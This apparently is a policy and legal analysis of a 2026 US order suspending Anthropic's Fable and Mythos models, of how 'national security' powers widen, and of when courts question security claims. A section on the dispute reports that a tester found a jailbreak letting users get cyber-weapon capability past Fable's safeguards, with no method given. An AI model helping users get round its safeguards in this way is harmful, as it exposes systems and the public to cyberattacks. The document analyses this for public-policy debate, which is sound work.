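IEEPA, the sanctions statute, reaches some transactions that export controls do not. The Treasury has used it to bar Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. Harvard Law Review concluded that an existing emergency over threats to US communications technology would have been an even weaker basis than export law for the order against Anthropic, because the executive order declaring that emergency was aimed at imports and at specific foreign adversaries.

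IEEPA also bars the president from regulating "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that a model and its answers are informational materials too. The government could reply that the Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists. Most answers don't exist until someone asks the question, so they resemble a consultant's report more than a published book.

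Export rules have a similar exemption for software already widely available to the public. It seems not to apply, because Anthropic never published the weights. But if Commerce insists that using a model amounts to receiving it, Anthropic could answer that it had already given Fable to anyone who wanted an account. This argument would not work for Mythos, which few customers could use.

The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, saying the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion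 accused the government of exceeding both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. Legion had to argue that the government had exceeded its legal powers because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies.

Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order. Commerce could therefore send another developer the same letter without having to explain why an adverse ruling did not apply. An 18-day order can badly damage a small company and end before a judge decides whether it was legal.

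### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable to do things its safeguards should have blocked. They disagreed about how much harm it could do.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

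Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, presented the same risk. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company called the order a possible "misunderstanding".

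Amazon's reported role supports the government's case, because an investor has little reason to exaggerate a flaw that could shut down the company it invested in. Anthropic had an interest in keeping its new product on sale. It had also considered Mythos too dangerous for the public and relied on safeguards to make Fable safe enough, so even a narrow way around those safeguards deserved attention.

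The government's choice of remedy is harder to explain. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the order covered only foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Fable's flaw was uniquely dangerous, officials could have shown what Fable produced that GPT-5.5 did not.

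The administration's hostility to Anthropic also makes the administration's account less credible. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. In August Judge Lin found that the earlier measures against Anthropic reflected "a desire to make a public example" of it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling didn't concern the export order, which a different department issued, and officials who disliked the company could still have been right about the jailbreak.

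The end of the order doesn't show whether the flaw was serious. Anthropic may have fixed a serious flaw, or Commerce may have concluded that it was minor.

### Does voluntary testing stay voluntary?

Ten days before Anthropic received the letter, the White House published Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to bring AI into national security systems and sets up a voluntary framework for the government to test "covered frontier models". Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, saw it as an attempt to keep regulation light while responding to the cyber risks of models such as Mythos. A critic quoted by Just Security said the order took the right approach but did not go far enough, because the framework was not binding.

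A developer can decline a test without breaking the order, but the government can still use other powers against the company. It could demand test results under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did in 2023, or send an "is informed" letter about the model.

In Sacks's account of the Fable dispute, the administration asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and a binding letter followed. A developer that remembers how this request became an order will probably take the next request for a test seriously, even if it is called voluntary.

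Officials approached Anthropic about a specific flaw in a model already on sale, whereas there is no public evidence that they have punished a developer for declining a test under the June order. If a company declined and then released a safe model, officials might never contact it again. The Fable case also gives developers reason to doubt that cooperation will protect them. If Anthropic is right that the government already knew about the vulnerabilities, sharing that information before release did not prevent the shutdown.

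Voluntary schemes can work when backed by compulsory powers. Most food recalls in the United States are voluntary, although the Food and Drug Administration can order one. Congress allowed the agency to do so only when there is a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or mislabelled and will cause serious harm. The agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food itself, and a company that receives an order can get a prompt hearing. A food company therefore knows roughly what will happen if it refuses, but an AI developer doesn't, because neither the voluntary framework nor the export rules define how dangerous a jailbreak must be before Commerce can shut a model down.

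Amodei had proposed something closer to the food model on 10 June, two days before the letter. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. He wanted the government to have the power to block a model that testing showed to be unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

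Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, said Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought the order on Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that the company had invited far-reaching controls, but called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

The administration can fairly answer that Congress has not passed a law like the one Amodei wants, and that officials couldn't wait for one if they believed a cyber weapon was on public sale. That justifies an emergency power to suspend a model for a few days, but not withholding the evidence from the developer during that time or leaving the suspension in place without a deadline. Mandatory testing against a published standard would take away a developer's right to refuse a test, but the developer would know what its model had to pass to stay on sale.

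## How does a shared definition of national security erode?

A shared definition of national security erodes when officials use a power for things that nobody thought its wording covered when Congress granted it. The statute's words can stay the same while an agency adopts a reading of them that lawmakers, judges and companies don't share.

Some expansions of a legal term don't count as erosion. Congress, for example, voted publicly to widen the Defense Production Act to cover energy production, and anyone could read the result. Erosion also requires that the term had a settled meaning to begin with. Wolfers doubted in 1952 that "national security" had one, and he was probably right about the phrase in general. It makes more sense to look for erosion one statute at a time, because the debates over a statute and its early uses show what lawmakers expected from it.

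Several signs suggest that a definition is eroding:

- Officials apply old wording to a new subject without asking Congress to amend it.
- Lawmakers who voted for the power are surprised to learn how an agency uses it.
- The official's written reasons would fit almost any case.
- The measure would do little about the threat the official describes.
- The power stays in use after the original danger has passed.

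One sign alone proves little, since a surprised lawmaker may simply not have read the bill.

### Officials declare a new subject a security matter

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) explains that CFIUS used to review few deals and stepped in when the link to security was obvious. Its first case, in 1987, was the sale of a semiconductor company to Japan's Fujitsu. In 2019, CFIUS made a Chinese company give up its 60% stake in the dating app Grindr.

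The committee doesn't explain its decisions, but press reports suggested it feared the Chinese government could get sensitive data on US officials. The fear was reasonable, because a spy service could use such data for blackmail. Congress had also voted in 2018 to let the committee review more investments in companies that hold Americans' sensitive data. The committee's silence is harder to defend, because without an explanation, owners of other apps can't tell how sensitive their data must be before a sale becomes a security matter.

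Other new subjects had weaker links to security. Defense One's *How ‘National Security’ Took Over America* (2019) notes that the Trump administration called imported cars a national security threat. Many of those cars came from allies such as Canada, Germany and Japan.

### A secret opinion stretches a word

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders that FISA required. The programme also gathered phone and internet records in bulk. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote a secret opinion justifying the programme under the president's own constitutional powers. In 2004 the department's new leaders concluded that part of the programme was unlawful and prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to change it. The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005.

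In May 2006 the government moved the phone records to a new legal basis, section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find links they didn't yet know about. Most readers would take "relevant" to cover only the records of a suspect and perhaps of the people he called, but the court agreed with the government. Major phone companies then handed over the numbers, times and lengths of their customers' calls every day.

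The court renewed its orders roughly every 90 days, but until August 2013 none of its judges had written a full opinion, public or secret, on why section 215 allowed the programme. By then Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked one of the orders. When Congress renewed section 215 in 2011, the House Intelligence Committee had not shared the government's classified explanation of the programme with other members. Jim Sensenbrenner, who introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said Congress had never intended such a programme.

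In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act didn't authorise the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The government argued that Congress had accepted its reading of the law by renewing it. The judges replied that Congress could hardly have approved an interpretation that most people had no way of knowing about. In June Congress banned bulk collection under section 215, and the programme ended that November.

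The government did have some legal support, since more than a dozen surveillance court judges had approved the orders and a trial judge had upheld the programme in 2013. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

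### An emergency power outlasts its emergency

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had been in a declared emergency since 1933. Four declarations still in effect gave the president about 470 special statutory powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also requires each house to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

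By the start of 2026 presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act, and roughly 50 had not ended. President Carter declared the oldest still in force in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. The last hostages went home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

These totals make the problem look worse than it is. Most of the emergencies support sanctions on particular governments or groups, and relations with Iran have stayed hostile. The export control emergency is a better example of the problem. President Bush declared it in August 2001 because the main export control statute was about to expire. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but presidents kept renewing the emergency. Presidents do sometimes let an emergency end. In April 2023, President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency.

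### Agencies turn a foreign intelligence tool on Americans

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it gave the agency no "internal-security functions". Twenty years later President Johnson's administration wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. Over the next few years the CIA compiled files on about 7,200 Americans and an index of some 300,000 names. It found no evidence that foreign governments controlled the movement.

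The journalist Seymour Hersh revealed the operation in 1974. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which free speech and digital rights groups filed in support of Anthropic, cites his report and a Senate committee's 1976 finding that agencies had often used illegal or improper surveillance methods. The CIA was allowed to ask about foreign governments, but it had to study the protesters to answer the question. An officer who wanted a frontier model to search protesters' phone locations today could also say the search was needed to answer a question about foreign governments.

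The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is a more disputed example. Congress passed the 2018 supply chain law soon after the government banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal computers, but the D.C. Circuit has read the law to cover an American company's openly disclosed restrictions.

### Three explanations for the widening

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory, which tries to explain how an ordinary political issue becomes a security issue. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they studied how people come to see a military, environmental, economic, societal or political issue as a matter of survival.

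In their account, an official first presents something as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, the official can take "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", as quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*. If the audience doesn't accept it, the attempt fails, so under this theory officials can't turn anything they like into a security matter just by saying so. The theory's founders also saw security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, according to E-International Relations.

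The theory fits a president who campaigns for a border wall better than it fits the telephone records programme. Only a small group of officials, judges and legislators heard the claim about "relevant" records, so the public never had a chance to accept it. Similarly, the Commerce Department can restrict a company's exports by letter without anyone else agreeing first. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) makes the related criticism that the theory explains why AI has become a security issue but offers little insight into how different governments then act on the threat.

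*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses the theory to predict that people will accept claims of danger more easily when an AI system is abstract and they have no experience of it. Security agencies can encourage this by classifying information. The paper also predicts that commercial AI will be harder to present as a threat if researchers publish their work and share their code.

Drezner, an American political scientist, puts more weight on incentives. In *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything* (2024), he describes how the list of national security issues grows because advocates and politicians want the label for the attention and money it brings, while old issues seldom leave the list. He warns that "if everything is defined as national security, nothing is a national security priority", so the government may miss a real danger.

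Issues do sometimes lose their national security status. Think Global Health's *National security debate global health enters new phase* replies to Drezner that American politicians have become so divided over pandemics and climate change that both issues are losing that status about as much as they are gaining it. It also argues that decades of calling pandemics a security priority did little to prepare the country for Covid-19. Labeling an issue a security priority may therefore bring in less money than advocates hope.

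Eichensehr and Hwang look mainly at Congress. In their account, Congress granted the executive its wider powers over investment and pressed it to use them, because both parties wanted to counter China. This agreement left few people in government with a reason to object.

Drezner's ratchet explains well why presidents keep renewing old emergencies, since a president gains little by ending one and may look weak. Eichensehr and Hwang better explain the growth of investment review. Secrecy explains the telephone records programme better than either account does, because most of the people who might have objected didn't know about it.

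### Have the threats changed too?

Some of the widening reflects real changes in the world. Bunk's *The Strange Career of National Security* describes how the historian Edward Mead Earle argued for the word "security" over "defence" in the era of Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. He thought "defence" suggested waiting until the enemy was at the gates, which would be suicidal in an age of air power. Germany and Japan had also treated their whole economies as part of their preparations for war. A review of Andrew Preston's history *Total Defense* in the Claremont Review of Books adds that Americans needed a new vocabulary of security largely because their economic interests had spread abroad.

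The term's early supporters wanted it to cover a lot, which suggests that it was never narrow and clear. But Earle tied his wider meaning to specific changes, such as the advantage that aircraft gave an attacker, and others could check whether he was right about them.

Drezner accepts that technology and globalisation have increased the number of unconventional threats. Modern Diplomacy's *The Securitization of Everything* (2026) argues that security language has taken over almost every area of policy, but accepts that some of the new threats are real. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which grew out of dozens of discussions with American security leaders, makes a stronger case for treating AI as a security issue. It notes that the United States planned its current defence programmes when almost nobody foresaw broadly capable AI, and concludes that those programmes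 can't preserve security without deep changes.

Even if that is right, a new threat shows only that the government may need a new power, not that an old statute already grants it. The September 11 attacks revealed a real danger, and the government could have openly asked Congress for the authority to collect phone records in bulk. It would have had to explain why it needed them, and Congress might have refused.

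### Is a commercial model a security asset?

Even critics of government surveillance accept that the cyber risk is real. Guariglia told Congress in June that recent models, together with the software that lets them act, had "dramatically reduced the skill required to find vulnerabilities". The government can reasonably take an interest in a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software, even if its developer sells it for writing marketing copy.

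The biological risk is harder to judge from outside. A model might explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Biden's 2023 order generally required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but developers could at least tell which models the order covered.

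Developers have also described their products as security assets. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes their submissions to the government's AI Action Plan. Anthropic wrote that AI systems would have significant national security implications and called for stronger security frameworks, while Amazon argued that open markets served national security best. The paper argues that such language turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival and makes regulation hard to defend. The companies also can't easily object when officials use the same language to justify more control.

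Whether treating a frontier model as a security asset erodes the shared definition of national security depends on what officials do with the label. The table lists evidence that would help to tell a fair response from erosion.

| What to check | Fair response | Erosion | What happened to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Officials name a capability and test it | Officials cite security in general terms | Officials named a jailbreak in June but published no test of it |
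| Similar models | The same danger brings the same treatment | One company gets special treatment | Officials reportedly planned no limits on comparable models |
| Remedy | It reduces the danger | It leaves most of the danger in place | The export order covered foreigners but not American criminals |
| Duration | It ends when the danger does | It continues without new evidence | The export order ended after 18 days, while the designation remains in force |

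On this evidence, the government had good reason to watch Anthropic's models closely, but its treatment of the company looks more like an erosion of the shared definition of national security. Classified test results could change that judgment.

In a useful cyber test, researchers would give the same people the jailbroken model, a rival model and ordinary hacking tools, then count the working attacks they produced with each. For biology, researchers could compare how well people performed safe laboratory tasks with and without the model. The government could publish the overall results without revealing dangerous details.

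How the government handles the flaws a model finds would also be evidence. Guariglia points out that the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft's Windows secret to use it for spying, and that hostile hackers later exploited it with the NSA's own tool, EternalBlue. If officials restrict a model because it finds dangerous flaws, they should want those flaws fixed. An agency that keeps the flaws secret may have a good intelligence reason, but it isn't mainly protecting the public from them.

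Even specialists use "AI security" to mean different things, such as preventing the theft of a model or protecting the public from harm it could cause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes a common vocabulary among its proposals for the field.

### What other developers can learn from the label

Within about a week, Hegseth treated Anthropic as both essential to the military and a danger to it. Other developers can't easily tell from this how to avoid the same treatment.

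Suppose a small company sells the Navy a model that summarises medical records, and wants to avoid being excluded as Anthropic was. It could drop its foreign suppliers, but the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic wasn't about foreign suppliers. It could train its model never to refuse a request, but OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and still works on classified networks. It could keep its disagreements private. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that this might have helped Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's speech wasn't the reason for its exclusion.

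The Pentagon can reply that the D.C. Circuit has made the rule clearer. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer can conclude from this that it should accept the Pentagon's terms.

But that lesson is about bargaining, so it won't help anyone build a more secure model. The ruling makes it easier to predict that a court will uphold a designation, but it doesn't help predict which company the Pentagon will designate next.

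Companies can't easily solve this with better contracts. Businesses usually draft contracts carefully to reduce later disputes, but Eichensehr and Hwang found that this works poorly when a security review can upset a deal unpredictably. Anthropic had already put its restrictions in a written policy that covered the Pentagon's use of Claude, and this didn't protect the company. Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control* similarly argues that foreign investors may stay away if they can't predict which deals the government will review.

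### Have developers gone quiet or changed their terms?

FIRE et al. predicted that the designation would discourage other companies from speaking, because anyone dealing with the administration would expect punishment for refusing a request. They cited other cases, including a 2025 letter in which the Homeland Security secretary called sanctions on Harvard a warning to all universities. The groups were arguing for Anthropic and did not measure how companies behaved. But the government did not dispute in court that its response to Anthropic would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

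There is some evidence that companies changed their behaviour. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model even for civilian work, and by May seven other companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. But the agreements are weak evidence that those companies acted out of fear. The Pentagon had ordered officials to seek such terms in January, before it blacklisted anyone, and a customer that large can often get what it wants through ordinary bargaining.

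There is also evidence to the contrary. Three days after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI published stricter wording on surveillance, which a company afraid of the Pentagon would have had reason to avoid. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, as did two technology trade groups, CCIA and Chamber of Progress. Anthropic continued its litigation, and Amodei still argued for binding AI rules.

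Most of these speakers had less to lose than a small defence contractor. Advocacy groups don't depend on Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic has billions of dollars in other revenue. If a start-up drops a restriction before it meets the Pentagon's negotiators, there is no public record of it. The best way to find out whether this is happening would be to compare developers' draft contracts from before and after 27 February, but almost none of those drafts are public.

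## When will courts question a national security claim?

A US court will examine a national security claim if the challenger can prove a personal injury, make the case without secret evidence and name a law that the government broke. A company that the government has publicly blacklisted can often do all this, but a person flagged by an AI system usually can't, because nobody tells her about the flag.

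Suppose an American translator in Chicago often emails clients in Beirut. She reads in a newspaper that an intelligence agency has used a frontier model to search messages gathered under Section 702 for Americans who deserve closer scrutiny. She suspects that the model flagged her, and she wants a judge to decide whether the search was legal.

### Proving an injury

A plaintiff's first problem is standing, the rule that people can sue in federal court only over an injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a threatened injury counts only if it is "certainly impending".

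The plaintiffs in *Clapper* were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who, like the translator, talked to foreigners the government might well be watching. They challenged Section 702 and lost by five votes to four. The majority thought they could only speculate about whom the government would target, and called their theory a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities", according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. The ban on targeting Americans also counted against them, because it meant they had to show that the government would target one of their contacts, according to LibreTexts' *Clapper v. Amnesty Int'l USA*. Some had spent money on precautions, such as flying abroad to talk in person, but this didn't give them standing either, as Willamette Law Online's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) notes.

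The translator would have to prove even more to challenge the flag itself. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had been sent to businesses sue over the false label. It held that the rest had no concrete injury, because the label had stayed in the bureau's internal files. An agency that kept its model's flag to itself could argue that the translator had no concrete injury either. She would do better to challenge the collection of her messages, if she could prove it.

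People have mostly got past this obstacle through leaks and prosecutions. The American Civil Liberties Union could challenge the bulk collection of phone records because the order Edward Snowden leaked was addressed to its own phone company. Prosecutors must tell defendants when they use evidence derived from FISA surveillance, and the government cited this duty in *Clapper* to argue that somebody would be able to challenge Section 702. But at the time, prosecutors were not telling defendants when Section 702 surveillance had led them to other evidence. The Justice Department changed that practice later in 2013. The translator might still never learn of a model's flag if it only prompted agents to start an ordinary investigation.

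### Keeping secrets out of court

If the translator did prove that the agency had her messages, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed, and the Air Force refused to give their widows the accident report. The Supreme Court ruled for the Air Force without reading the report. It held that the head of a department must claim the privilege personally and the judge must find a reasonable danger to security, but the judge need not always read the document first.

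The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case, because the Air Force could have been trying to protect details of the bomber itself.

The translator would need the instructions given to the model, its output about her and its error rate, and the government could claim that all three were secret. A plaintiff can lose for lack of such evidence, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole suit if the government can't defend itself without revealing secrets.

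FISA has a procedure for a judge to review surveillance in private, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in March 2022 that this procedure does not replace the privilege, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). Members of Muslim communities in California had tried to use the procedure after alleging that the FBI sent an informant to spy on them. A trial judge dismissed most of their claims because hearing them would "require or unjustifiably risk disclosure of secret and classified information", as quoted in Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga*. An appeals court then ruled that FISA's procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court rejected that ruling partly because FISA never mentions the privilege, so Congress could reverse the result by mentioning it. The justices did not decide whether the government's secrecy claim in that case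 was valid.

### Laws that keep judges out

Congress can also limit who may sue, and where. The D.C. Circuit noted that the law behind the Pentagon's surviving designation of Anthropic allows one kind of petition to one court and bars all other review. The government suggested that this law also barred the court from suspending the designation while the case went on. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, the judges refused the suspension on other grounds and did not decide whether the law barred it.

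In the phone records case, the government argued that Congress meant to let only the companies that received the orders challenge them. The appeals court in New York rejected the argument. If the court had accepted it, similar reasoning could have allowed the translator's phone company to sue, but not the translator.

Other statutes give an official so much discretion that a judge has no standard to apply. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he said he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone when he deemed it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States", and the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether the dismissal was reasonable. They could still hear a claim that the dismissal violated the Constitution. If the CIA employed the translator and dismissed her over a model's flag, she could argue in court that the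 agency had punished her for her religion, but not that the model was wrong.

### Deference on the merits

Even if the translator overcomes these obstacles, the judge may defer to the executive's judgment. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance, partly because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that an employment board could not review whether the denial was right, and said courts should be reluctant to intrude on such judgments unless Congress tells them to. If the translator applied for work at a naval base and the Navy refused her a clearance because of the flag, a judge would probably not examine how heavily the model weighted her emails to Beirut.

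In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court extended deference to a much larger measure. Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most of them majority-Muslim, after calling during his campaign for a ban on Muslims. The Court considered his statements but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to its stated security purpose. It upheld the policy 5–4.

A year later, the justices were less trusting. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), they rejected the administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it "seems to have been contrived". Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* tries to reconcile the two cases. It proposes that judges defer when the executive makes an operational decision, such as which model to run on a military network. When the executive imposes a punishment, it proposes that judges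 ask whether the security reason fits the punishment and whether the record contradicts that reason.

Some trial judges already take roughly this approach. Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that officials had revoked it in retaliation for his work. *Egan* therefore doesn't protect every clearance decision, at least when the president has publicly attacked the person who lost the clearance.

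The proposal works well for Zaid and for blacklisted companies, but it would do little for the translator. Looking for pretext exposes officials who lie about their reasons, and the officials who rejected her may sincerely believe a model that is wrong.

### Who decides what a statute means?

Judges defer less when a case is about what a law means. Under *Youngstown*, they already have to ask what Congress authorised. Until 2024, if a statute was unclear, they generally had to accept a reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about who pays for government observers on fishing boats, and judges must now find the best reading themselves.

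*Loper Bright* could help the translator if she ever got a hearing, because a judge would have to decide independently whether asking a model to find suspicious relationships counts as a "query" under FISA. But Congress can still delegate a decision to an agency, and then the judge checks only that the agency stayed within its limits. Many security statutes delegate this way, with phrases such as "as he deems necessary". *Loper Bright* also interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't cover the president's own orders.

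The major questions doctrine limits the executive more strongly. It requires an agency that claims a power of extraordinary economic or political significance to show "clear congressional authorization" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The Supreme Court has used it to reject plans to cancel $430 billion in student debt and to require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers. The doctrine might apply to a programme that scores the whole population, but almost certainly not to a decision to flag one person.

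### How far does the tariff ruling reach?

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA, the sanctions statute, doesn't let the president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation. The majority reasoned that "regulate" doesn't normally include taxing. Even the government agreed, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to regulate share trading doesn't include a power to tax it.

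The ruling does not directly limit security measures other than tariffs, and The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) fairly calls the holding "narrow, but significant". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court would not "set forth the metes and bounds" of the president's power over imports under the Act. The majority called tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from the powers the Act lists, such as blocking property and prohibiting transactions. A president could therefore still try to use the Act to stop American companies from dealing with a foreign AI laboratory. The government says judges cannot review the declaration of an emergency, and the justices did not decide that question.

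Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett supported the part of the opinion on the major questions doctrine. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from it, quoting Jackson's remark in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". They also rejected an exemption for foreign affairs, but only for tariffs, because the president has no peacetime tariff power of his own, though he does command the military. Justice Kagan and two colleagues thought the doctrine unnecessary in the case, and the three dissenters would not have applied it. A developer that relied on the doctrine against a Pentagon order would struggle to find five votes.

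The majority's ordinary reasoning could be more useful to developers. Six justices read "regulate" in light of the words around it, which is how Anthropic wanted the D.C. Circuit to read "manipulate". They also treated the fact that no earlier president had claimed a tariff power under IEEPA as strong evidence that none existed. A developer could make the same argument against the June 2026 export order, the first to restrict access to an AI model. The argument would be weaker there, because presidents had almost 50 years to use IEEPA for tariffs but have had only a few to control frontier models.

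*Learning Resources* could also help the government. The majority distinguished an older trade law that lets the president act "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and called that language sweeping. The Defense Production Act uses similar words for priority orders, so an administration could cite the opinion to argue that Congress gave it wide discretion under that Act. A developer would answer that retraining a model, like a tariff, is a different kind of demand.

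### When Congress names the threat

The executive's position is much stronger when Congress has written the security measure itself, as in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and barred American companies from distributing or hosting the app unless ByteDance sold it.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025. It assumed the law burdened free speech and asked whether it served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The justices accepted the government's concern that China could use data on TikTok's 170 million American users to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. They gave weight to the government's predictions about China and didn't require proof that China had already used TikTok's data this way.

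Judges blocked Trump's TikTok ban in 2020, when he relied only on a general statute, IEEPA. The 2024 law, by contrast, specified the company, the danger and the remedy. The Court also based its decision on public evidence, though the government had offered classified material. A law restricting a particular foreign model because of the data it collects would have a good chance of surviving on the same reasoning. *TikTok* gives much less support to a president who restricts an American model under a general security statute.

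The executive may not act on a security reason even after a court accepts it. Trump took office three days after the ruling, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and then extended the delay several times.

### Why a blacklisted company gets further

The table compares the translator's position with Anthropic's after the Pentagon designated it.

| What the challenger needs | The translator | Anthropic |
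|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the act | A newspaper report about a programme | Public posts and a formal notice |
| An injury | A suspected flag in a secret file | Lost contracts and customers |
| Evidence | Probably classified | Emails, contracts and the Pentagon's own memo |
| Signs of a bad motive | None she can see | Officials' posts attacking the company |

Anthropic's financial loss helped its case even in the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against it. The court accepted in April that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government if it won later. But a company's public statements can also hurt its case. The judges cited Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, along with evidence that the dispute had made Claude more popular. They also treated his accusation that the Pentagon was telling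 "straight up lies" as a sign that the company and the Pentagon could no longer work together.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), by contrast, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated officials' public attacks as evidence of retaliation. She agreed that judges owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that invoking national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate". According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions because the statute in its case didn't require a bad motive on Anthropic's part.

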